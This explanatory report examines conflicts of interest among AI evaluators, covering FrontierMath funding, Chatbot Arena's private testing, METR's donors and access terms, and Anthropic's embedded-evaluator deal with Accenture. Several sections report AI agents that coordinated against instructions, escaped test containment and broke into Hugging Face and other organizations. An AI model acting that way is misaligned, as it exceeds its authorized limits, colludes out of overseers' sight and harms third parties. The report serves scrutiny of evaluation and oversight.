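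Later experiments with GPT-5 give some idea of how much the setup can affect scores. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5's score rose from 25 to 29 percent when Epoch allowed it ten times as many tokens, although some of that increase may have been due to chance. When Epoch ran the model 32 times, it solved 46 percent of the problems at least once. A scaffold that made those 32 attempts and always recognized a correct answer would therefore score 46 percent with the same underlying model. Real scaffolds can't do this perfectly, but a developer with enough computing power could gain some of the difference between 29 and 46 percent.

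A less innocent explanation is that OpenAI's access helped o3 in some way that the researcher overlooked or concealed when denying it. OpenAI may also have announced the score from its most favorable setup and compared it with the 2 percent that other models had scored under ordinary conditions. Readers could easily misunderstand such a comparison even if both numbers were accurate.

Several things changed between the two tests, so the public evidence isn't enough to tell which of these readings is right. Separating them would have required running OpenAI's December system on problems the company had never seen. Epoch had no such set ready in December, and a later holdout can't show what an earlier system would have scored.

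### What later holdouts found

In 2025, Epoch finished a harder set called Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned. It contains 50 research-level problems, two of them public. OpenAI received 28 of the rest with their solutions, while Epoch withheld both the statements and the solutions of the other 20. Without the statements, OpenAI could not simply hire mathematicians to solve those 20 in advance, as Romer had worried it could with the earlier set.

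In the first half of 2026, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared how an OpenAI model did on the two kinds of problem. Epoch had access to the model before release.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Statements OpenAI could see | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI could see | 237 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro's score where OpenAI had the solutions | 52% | 25% |
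| GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the held-out problems | 42% | 55% |

The gap in Tiers 1–3 is in the direction one would expect if access had helped, and the Tier 4 gap is in the opposite direction. Epoch found neither gap statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems across two runs, and according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, five of them were among the 20 that OpenAI couldn't see.

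These results are reassuring, but the samples are small. Only 53 problems in Tiers 1–3 had hidden solutions, so the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points and is consistent with anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage. OpenAI also had the statements of all 290 problems, so the comparison can detect only the added benefit of having the solutions. The Tier 4 comparison can also detect the benefit of having the statements, but it includes only 20 hidden problems. Either comparison could mislead if the hidden problems happened to be harder or easier than the others. Testing other companies' models on the same split would help to rule that out, because those companies had seen neither part.

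Holdout questions also become less secure with use, since the developer of a closed model may log them. Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, through another company's servers for data security. An evaluator of an unreleased OpenAI model cannot do this and has to rely on OpenAI's promise not to keep or read the questions.

### What Epoch changed afterwards

In June 2025, Sevilla wrote that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath results. He committed Epoch to keeping ownership of its future benchmarks and giving AI companies equal access to them, either by publishing the questions or by offering every company the same paid terms. For these benchmarks, Epoch would also tell all contributors who was paying and name the funders by the time of release. Tier 4 was still unreleased but kept the older arrangement, with OpenAI as the only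 company that had access.

Two later jobs for other developers had better terms. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and committed to publishing the results whatever they were. Grok 4 scored 2 percent on Tier 4, a poor result for xAI. The score partly reflected technical errors, which affected eight of the 48 problems and which Epoch's rules generally counted as wrong answers. Epoch disclosed this and also said that one of its settings followed xAI's recommendation.

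Google DeepMind paid for the other evaluation, which tested its research system for mathematicians. According to *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers themselves, while the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. This prevented Google from preparing for particular questions. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time. The score is not directly comparable with earlier ones because Google's system had no token limit, while Epoch's standard test does.

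OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the FrontierMath problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the current version, released on June 12, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42 percent of the original 350. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a 2026 client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit," presumably the same review. If so, OpenAI paid to correct a benchmark that it had funded and on which its own models compete.

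Corrections to a benchmark can change its rankings. In January 2026, Epoch fixed two faulty Tier 4 problems and credited only OpenAI models with correct answers to them. Strong models are the most likely to have found right answers that a faulty grader rejected, so this is not evidence of favoritism. Epoch also published the change and named the models, so readers know which results to check.

Readers now know far more about who supports the benchmark than they did in November 2024. The *Funders* list gives amounts for most donations, including $70,000 from the foundation Coefficient Giving for improvements to FrontierMath, and Epoch has thanked OpenAI for the credits that paid for its 32 runs of GPT-5. But the list gives no amounts for commercial clients. Unlike with the evaluator in the hypothetical example, outsiders therefore can't work out what share of Epoch's income comes from OpenAI,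 or how much Epoch would lose if OpenAI left.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Unlike FrontierMath, Chatbot Arena rates models by users' votes. On the site, which a group called LMSYS set up, a user types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. Anyone can supply a question, so no developer can obtain a complete copy of the test in advance.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Chatbot Arena as a private evaluator because its operators hide part of the process. The paper also warns that some models may be overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on the site. A developer that often tests there can learn what voters prefer, such as a certain length or tone, and adjust its models to match.

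*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes a more direct advantage. Its central finding is that an undisclosed policy let a small group of preferred companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period the paper covers.

Developers have a legitimate reason to test privately, since they want to know before release how ordinary people will react to a model. A ranking crowded with abandoned prototypes would also be of little use to readers. But it is unfair to let some companies discard their bad results while readers assume that each company had one attempt.

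It also undermines the statistics behind the ranking. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each chatbot a rating *R* such that the chance of A beating B is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On this scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of votes against the lower-rated model. The method assumes its input results are an unbiased sample. When companies remove their low scores, the remaining ones are too high on average.

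*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested whether submitting several versions of a model raises the best score, both in a simulation and on Chatbot Arena. In the simulation, trying ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On Chatbot Arena, the researchers entered several private versions of their own and found that even a few could bring large gains. Submitting more versions could help even when the models were identical.

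### The best of ten

The advantage from identical models comes entirely from luck, and it is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer submits ten versions that are equally good. Each measured score equals the true score plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution. The chance that any one error is below 1.5 standard deviations is about 93.3 percent. The chance that all ten are below it is

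0.933^10 ≈ 0.50

So half the time, the best of the ten scores will be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the true score. The average gap is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard deviations, because the best score is occasionally much higher. This average grows with the number of attempts, but more and more slowly.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
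|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

The size of this effect in rating points depends on the number of votes. If a model faces opponents of about its own strength whose ratings are already well known, the standard deviation of its rating error after *n* votes is roughly 347 ÷ √n points. With 1,000 votes it is about 11 points, so the highest-rated of ten identical models would be rated about 17 points too high. That could change the order of closely ranked models, but it is far less than 100 points.

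To gain 100 points by choosing the best of ten versions, a developer would need the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone would produce that much spread only if each version had fewer than 30 votes, so most of a gain that large would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

These two sources of gain should be treated differently. A developer that makes ten different versions and releases the most popular one partly deserves its higher rating, because its product is more popular. The part due to luck would disappear if the site discarded the private votes and collected new ones for the chosen version. But new votes would not remove the advantage of having learned what the site's voters like. To judge that advantage, readers would need to know at least how many versions each developer had tried.

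The same arithmetic limits how much luck could have raised o3's score. On 180 problems, a model with a true score of 25 percent has a standard error of at most about 3.2 percentage points per run. Picking the best of ten runs would add no more than about 5 points on average. Luck alone could not have raised a score from 2 percent to 25 percent, so the setup, the problems or the model must account for most of the increase.

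### The same advantages in a safety test

A developer wants a high score on a capability benchmark but usually wants a low one on a test for dangerous abilities, so on such a test it gains by publishing the lowest of several results.

Suppose a company may release a model without extra safeguards only if it scores below 45 percent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Suppose also that every version's true score is 50 percent, and that random error has a standard deviation of 4 points. A single version would pass by luck about 11 percent of the time. If the company tests ten versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 67 percent. A report on the version it chose could be accurate and still mislead readers if it didn't mention the other nine.

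Advance access to the questions can also distort a safety test. A developer could train its model to refuse the test questions, and the model might still answer similar ones. An evaluator could detect this with held-out questions, provided the developer had not logged them during an earlier test.

An inflated capability score is also easier to expose after release than a misleadingly low score on a safety test. Mathematicians can try the model on their own problems, and Epoch could run o3 four months after OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders who doubt a low score for dangerous knowledge can usually test only the public version, which has safeguards. Evaluators therefore have more reason in safety tests to decide in advance which version counts and to record how many versions the developer tried.

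## METR: an evaluator that refuses developers' money

METR refuses developers' money to try to avoid the problem Epoch AI had when it took money from OpenAI and later had to correct the terms. METR is a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside a research center led by a former OpenAI employee, and became a separate organization in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of an outside group that should get lasting, employee-like access to AI companies. Critics replied that METR was too close to Anthropic for the job.

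### What METR declines and what it accepts

METR reports that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees," including executives. The rule seems to have been looser once. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, by METR's founder, Beth Barnes, appears to describe a policy that let AI company employees other than senior decision-makers donate, as long as their gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

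METR's named donors include the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, people from the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the grant was about $17 million. METR also receives money from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and donations recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

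The published list gives no amounts and ends with "many others." METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) outlines a confidentiality policy that sorts information about funding and relationships with AI companies into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Absence from the list is therefore poor proof that a person or organization has given METR nothing.

In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million in total contributions that METR's tax filing shows for 2024. The comparison probably exaggerates METR's growth, because a commitment can cover several years. The Audacious grant alone was larger than all the contributions METR reported for the year it announced the grant. The summary in METR's *Updates* lists the work the new money will pay for, but not the donors or the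 period their commitments cover. The new donors' names matter more than those of earlier donors, because the new donors could supply most of METR's budget for some time.

METR still accepts free model access and tokens. In one investigation in the summer of 2026, it used an estimated $400,000 of credits, about 3 percent of its 2024 contributions. With $71 million in commitments, METR could pay for that much use of a public model, but it could not buy access to an unreleased one.

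### What the companies still decide

METR once acknowledged, in a statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had no formal access commitments from developers. By early 2026 it had reached written agreements with several of them, and it is unusually open about the terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report is a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

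Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain evaluation reports to the developer for review and approval. In those cases, the developer paid METR nothing but could still veto the text, as the developer with the quarterly contract could in the hypothetical example. METR had no fee to lose, but it still couldn't publish those reports without the developer's approval.

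The 2026 terms still left the companies with a good deal of power. Any of them could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones that started, much as readers of Chatbot Arena couldn't tell how many versions a developer had tried. The companies could also redact or anonymize nonpublic information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it says some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

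METR also admits that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgment. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful author might cut such a claim anyway, so the omission suggests bias only if METR kept flattering claims of the same quality. Outsiders would need to see the private reports to check this.

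Later work for single companies raises the same difficulty. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, calls METR's November study of AI progress at Anthropic "heavily redacted." Readers can tell little about the importance of the missing text from its length, so they have to trust METR's opinion of it.

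### The claimed ties to Anthropic

Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone* (2026) names David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics of METR's relationship with the large AI companies. It also points to METR staff who used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and to donors linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put a lot of money into work on AI risk.

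In a social media post, Kevin Bass (2026) makes the much stronger accusation that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll." He claims that Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, holds more than $7 billion in Anthropic stock and is the main source of money for the groups around METR. If Anthropic failed, he argues, many of METR's funders would fail too, so METR cannot risk harming the company.

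*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommends grants that Good Ventures mainly funds. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant. It is unsigned and contains a large arithmetic error. It describes a pledge of up to $37.8 billion by Anthropic's founders as roughly seven times the $336 million that Coefficient Giving had distributed, but the pledge is more than 100 times as large.

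METR's own disclosures support some of these claims much better than others.

| Claimed tie | What METR's records support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | METR reports taking no company money, but does take free access and tokens | The total value of the tokens |
| Good Ventures funds METR | The donor list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving | Whether its money arrives through pooled funds or is part of the $71 million |
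| Early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn funds METR | The list includes recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes as Tallinn-backed | The amounts, and whether any of the money was his |
| METR's staff have personal ties to AI companies | METR has disclosed strong social ties and a shared workplace | Which staff with such ties worked on which reviews |

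The payroll claim is wrong on the available evidence. The Good Ventures claim has some historical basis, since *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Open Philanthropy gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. But the article presents METR as having later moved away from this funding. Even if Bass's figures for the stock are right, they don't show that METR depends on it.

The link through Tallinn is less prominent in the dispute but somewhat better supported. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and observes its board meetings, and METR itself lists the fund he backs. The size of the link is unknown, however, and because the fund has several backers, its recommendation doesn't show whose money METR received.

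METR's rule, as worded on its donor page, also leaves a gap because it bars money from AI companies and their employees but does not mention outside shareholders. The rule would stop Anthropic's founders from giving to METR directly while they work at Anthropic. It is less clear whether it covers their gifts to a pooled fund whose managers then choose METR, because the founders would not have directed the donation. METR could close much of this gap by asking pooled funds to identify large donors with stakes in AI companies and publishing the amounts.

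Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in Constellation, a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accounting firm with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

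*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extended the criticism to evaluators more broadly. It notes, for example, that a METR board member and former chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Because of such overlaps, when one organization appears to confirm another's work, the confirmation may be less independent than it looks.

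METR says it tries to avoid conflicts of interest and that its assessments disclose any that remain. Barnes, who formerly worked at OpenAI, wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI stock to reduce real or perceived conflicts. Selling stock can leave other obligations to a former employer in place, and Barnes had also signed an agreement not to disparage OpenAI. She recalled no decision made out of fear of a financial penalty, but thought that signing had probably had some effect.

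### What an interested donor could influence

A donor with Anthropic stock would have a financial interest in how METR treats Anthropic, but a donation does not by itself give the donor any say over a report. The donor's power would most likely come from deciding whether to renew the funding, as it does for a developer that pays. A donor could also favor some subjects over others, for instance by paying for research on future AI risks but not for checks on whether a company kept its promises. In the long run, a large donor helps decide which evaluators exist.

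Evidence of such influence would include a grant agreement that gives the donor a right to see drafts, emails showing that METR changed a finding after a donor complained, or a donor cutting its support soon after a critical report. Without such evidence, researchers could ask reviewers with no ties to Anthropic to assess the same material as METR. If these reviewers were consistently harsher about Anthropic but agreed with METR about OpenAI, that would be a serious warning sign.

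In the early 2026 pilot, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons of the companies' capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for rival companies to take part, but also hid the information readers would need to see whether METR favored one of them.

Bass's theory can also explain opposite results. He can say that METR is protecting the stock if it reassures the public about Anthropic, and that it is promoting the fears that bring in money for regulation if it warns about AI. We therefore can't use the theory to tell a biased evaluator from an honest one. It would be testable if it predicted something more specific, such as METR treating Anthropic more gently than OpenAI for the same fault.

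METR has described the companies' influence over it in its own reports, so that influence is much better documented than the donors'. This does not rule out donor influence, because METR's staff would more easily recall an argument over a redaction than a test they never proposed.

### The same charge against SaferAI

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes a similar accusation against SaferAI, an organization that grades AI companies on their risk management. Tallinn is reportedly its main funder, and an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board reportedly comments on technical projects, including the method behind the ratings. The article also says that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. These claims need checking against SaferAI's accounts and list of advisers. If true, the adviser's role would be a more direct source of influence than a donation, because someone who helps set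 the criteria can raise a company's grade without taking part in the grading.

The ratings alone don't show whether SaferAI favors Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly ranks first every time, which could reflect either favoritism or better safety practices. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's grade from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The article counts three downgrades, although these figures show only two. A falling grade is some evidence against favoritism, but a stricter grader might have started lower or reduced the grade more.

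SaferAI's public method gives it one advantage over METR. People with no connection to Anthropic could apply its 65 criteria to the 12 companies it rates and compare the results. If the gap between Anthropic and its rivals were smaller in their results, SaferAI would have to explain why. Nobody can repeat METR's confidential reviews without the companies' permission.

### The Hugging Face investigation

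In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately in a security test coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented their findings on August 26. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, while Ryan Greenblatt was on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

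Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) described METR and Redwood as independent testing organizations. The terms of the work let them make some decisions independently, but not others.

| Decision right | Who held it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the evaluator | OpenAI invited the team |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates in scope, June 26 to July 13 |
| Access and time | OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice, for six days in all |
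| Methods | The team analyzed the data and ran its own experiments |
| Conclusions | The team, which made some edits after OpenAI commented |
| Publication and redaction | The team could publish its scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information |
| Renewal | OpenAI decides whether to invite outsiders after another incident |

METR took no payment, though the investigation used the $400,000 in credits. The team saw more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents, along with about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and raw reasoning. OpenAI also let the team send its models an unusually large number of requests to analyze the transcripts quickly. The material was far too much for three people to read, so they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

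The team's repeat visits are the best sign that OpenAI wanted more than a quick endorsement. After the team raised questions in an early draft about how OpenAI had built the datasets, the company invited them back to clarify. When the team complained in a second draft that the material was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts. The team still warned in the published version that a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing.

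Wijk and colleagues could not examine earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation or its planned repairs. An accident investigator would want to know about all of these, but they were outside the scope. The team also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The team's findings about the agents therefore don't show whether OpenAI handled the incident well, even if they are entirely right.

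On July 28, the day before the first visit, METR had published a description of what a thorough investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this included the ability to run every model involved, reproduce the behavior, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The team got transcripts, answers from staff and a chance to run experiments, but had no access to the training incidents, which might have shown whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

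OpenAI could redact anything nonpublic, not only dangerous instructions or trade secrets. The team's private report contained over 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, citing its intellectual property. The team paraphrased some of the others, marking the paraphrases. It also stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the team's conclusions, except where the report said so. Readers can therefore tell that material is missing, but only the team and OpenAI can judge how important it is.

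Wijk and colleagues admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. This worry affected their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their main claims. The worry is sensible as long as companies can refuse to cooperate, but it creates the kind of pressure METR hoped to avoid by refusing money. It also fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic's shareholders control METR, because those shareholders would have had little reason to spare OpenAI.

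Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, people had examined the incident only "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent." They called for a federal body, helped by specialists such as METR, that could compel companies to hand over documents and testify. METR would still need money and skilled staff under that arrangement, but it could criticize a company without risking not being invited back.

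### When outsiders learn that a test went wrong

Evaluators can also cause harm, and whoever discloses an accident shapes the first public account. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) records incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into other companies' systems during security tests. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic traced its cases to misconfigured evaluations going back to April. The dates for these incidents, and for a theft from METR, differ considerably.

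| Incident | When it happened | First public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 16, by Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breached three organizations | From April 2026 | July 30, by Anthropic |
| Attackers stole a key that METR used to query public models | March 2026 | August 31, by METR |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days, before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The earliest Anthropic incident took at least three months to become public. These intervals start when the incident happened, not when someone noticed it, so they don't show how long anyone kept a known incident secret.

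METR took at least five months to disclose the theft. It was the victim, and it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information (METR, 2026), so the delay did much less harm than it would have if METR's agents had attacked someone. In the same post, METR said an initial scan had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations, and it promised a fuller account. That result is reassuring but preliminary, and METR had more to lose than any other organization from finding evidence of hacking.

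An evaluator that sells its services has another reason to stay silent. Irregular, for example, is a private company that tests the security of AI models for developers. If a commercial tester's setup let a client's model attack an outsider, a public report would embarrass the tester and might break its promise of confidentiality to the client. If the tester used the same faulty setup for several developers, warning them all could reveal what had gone wrong at the first.

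The OECD's summary does not say who configured the tests in its cases, so it can't show whether paid testers have more accidents or disclose them later than unpaid ones. A useful comparison would need records of when the tester noticed each problem, told the developer, warned the victim and informed other clients with the same setup. Contracts could require testers to record these dates and to warn victims without waiting for the developer's approval. METR would need such a clause as much as a paid tester would, since it too depends on the developer's goodwill.

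## Anthropic's embedded evaluators: Accenture, METR and SecureBio

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its own staff. By mid-October it was working with three: Accenture, a consulting company that Anthropic pays; METR, which uses its own money; and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Only METR's terms come close to what Anthropic pledged.

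### The pledge

Amodei made the pledge on September 12 in "We Must Pace the Frontier," an essay in which he argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. According to Reuters, he said outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence."

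Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains what employee-like access is for. Embedded evaluators could observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to employees directly. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, look for risks it has overlooked, and report incidents. This would remove some limits that outside evaluators have faced. An embedded evaluator doesn't have to fit its work into the last eight days before a release. It could also look into earlier incidents in training, which the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack could not.

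As Reuters reports it, Amodei's promise about publication covers only the key findings, so a company could keep the promise and still remove most of the evidence behind those findings. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and five other companies signed in late September, didn't settle the terms of publication either. The one-page accord includes independent evaluation among four safety measures but has no rules for how evaluators should work, so each developer had to negotiate the details with its evaluators.

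### Accenture as evaluator, customer and sales partner

On September 18, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red teaming, tests of safeguards and alignment assessments (checks on whether a model behaves as its developers intended). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. These amounts are forecasts of spending, not fees that Anthropic owes Accenture. Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year from each company. METR's $71 million in commitments is a little over a third of that yearly amount.

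ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic will use other evaluators and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Accenture could therefore earn evaluation fees elsewhere, and Anthropic's other evaluators could notice what Accenture misses.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the company justified this by the "importance and urgency" of the work, but said that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources." *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that Anthropic's reason for not using such sources now is that they don't exist yet. The company therefore agrees with its critics about who should pay, but disagrees about what to do in the meantime,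 which could easily last longer than the five years of planned investment.

The two companies were already close before Accenture became an evaluator. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a multi-year commercial partnership with several parts:

- a joint Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a consulting practice built around Anthropic's model, Claude;
- training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff;
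- Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for tens of thousands of Accenture's developers;
- a new joint offering for the executives who run companies' information technology.

Anthropic called the Claude Code part its "largest ever deployment," as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI* reports.

Accenture is therefore a large customer of the company it evaluates, and it also earns money by helping other businesses use Claude. As a customer, it has good reason to want to know about faults in Claude, since its own developers would suffer from them. But it also sells Claude projects, and it would lose business if clients read that Claude is unsafe, even if Anthropic never complained about the report. Anthropic argues that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve its evaluations. That is plausible, but much of this knowledge comes from the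 consulting work that creates the conflict of interest.

Accenture could reduce the problem by separating Faculty's evaluators from the people who sell Claude. It would have to avoid tying the evaluators' pay or promotion to Claude sales, and stop sales staff from seeing draft reports. Readers would also need to know how much the commercial partnership is worth each year compared with the evaluation work. If the partnership is worth ten times as much, even a generous and secure evaluation fee would not protect Faculty from pressure within its parent company.

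### The researchers' minimum conditions

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and practitioners published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a group of twelve organizations that promote or carry out independent evaluation. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people from METR, SecureBio and Transluce, all of whom signed in a personal capacity. By mid-October the letter had more than 200 signatories.

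The letter sets five conditions. The first, on independence, contains three specific tests, which take up the first three rows of the table.

| Condition | The Accenture agreement | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator | Faculty belongs to Accenture, a separate company | Apparently |
| No other significant commercial business with the developer | Accenture is a major customer and sales partner | No |
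| No payment or reward that depends on the findings | Anthropic pays directly; no reported term links the pay to results | Unclear |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | The agreement is non-exclusive, and METR and SecureBio also work with Anthropic | Largely |
| Open methods, findings and terms, with limited redactions | Reporting rules were unsettled in September; Anthropic reserves approval over new firms' reports | Not so far |
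| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic is the payer, and no protection has been reported | Not so far |
| Access equal to that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic promises access "comparable to an employee's," with details unsettled | Promised |

The second row shows the clearest failure. The signatories don't forbid a developer to pay its evaluator, but they do forbid other significant business between the two. A joint consulting practice with 30,000 trained staff is significant in any ordinary sense.

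The third row is harder to judge because a contract can look fair and still reward leniency. Anthropic could pay Faculty the same fee for a harsh report as for a favorable one, then decline to renew the contract after a harsh one. The letter addresses this under retaliation, where the signatories ask for funding that evaluators can count on even after unflattering conclusions. A five-year fee that Anthropic could not cancel over a finding would do much to meet that condition.

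The ownership test also has a gap, since it stops a developer from owning its evaluator but does not stop an evaluator from owning part of the developer. Anthropic's own list of requirements, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), covers this gap by stating that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. It also rules out financial or operational dependence.

Some signatories have an interest in these rules, because a ban on other commercial business excludes large consultancies far more often than research nonprofits, and several signatories run organizations that could compete with Accenture for this work. The ban is still sensible, but nonprofits have other kinds of conflicts, and the Forum's rules may be weaker on those. The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, as an example of terms companies should adopt. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in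 *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's conflict rules have large loopholes. By his account, an evaluator's employees can pass the check on employment ties even if they recently left the developer, consulted for it, or are waiting for a job offer from it. Donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

He illustrates the problem with an invented family. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace what he gave up. The case is deliberately absurd, but each tie in it is of an ordinary kind. If Bak-Coleman is right about the loopholes, the Forum's rules would cover Accenture's published partnership but not a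 METR researcher who was hoping for a job at Anthropic.

### The October dispute over publication

Less than a month after the pledge, Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly asking for terms that contradicted it. In the week of October 12, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish and were still asking for strict editorial control as recently as October 5. The companies feared that people working inside one developer would take its secrets to a rival.

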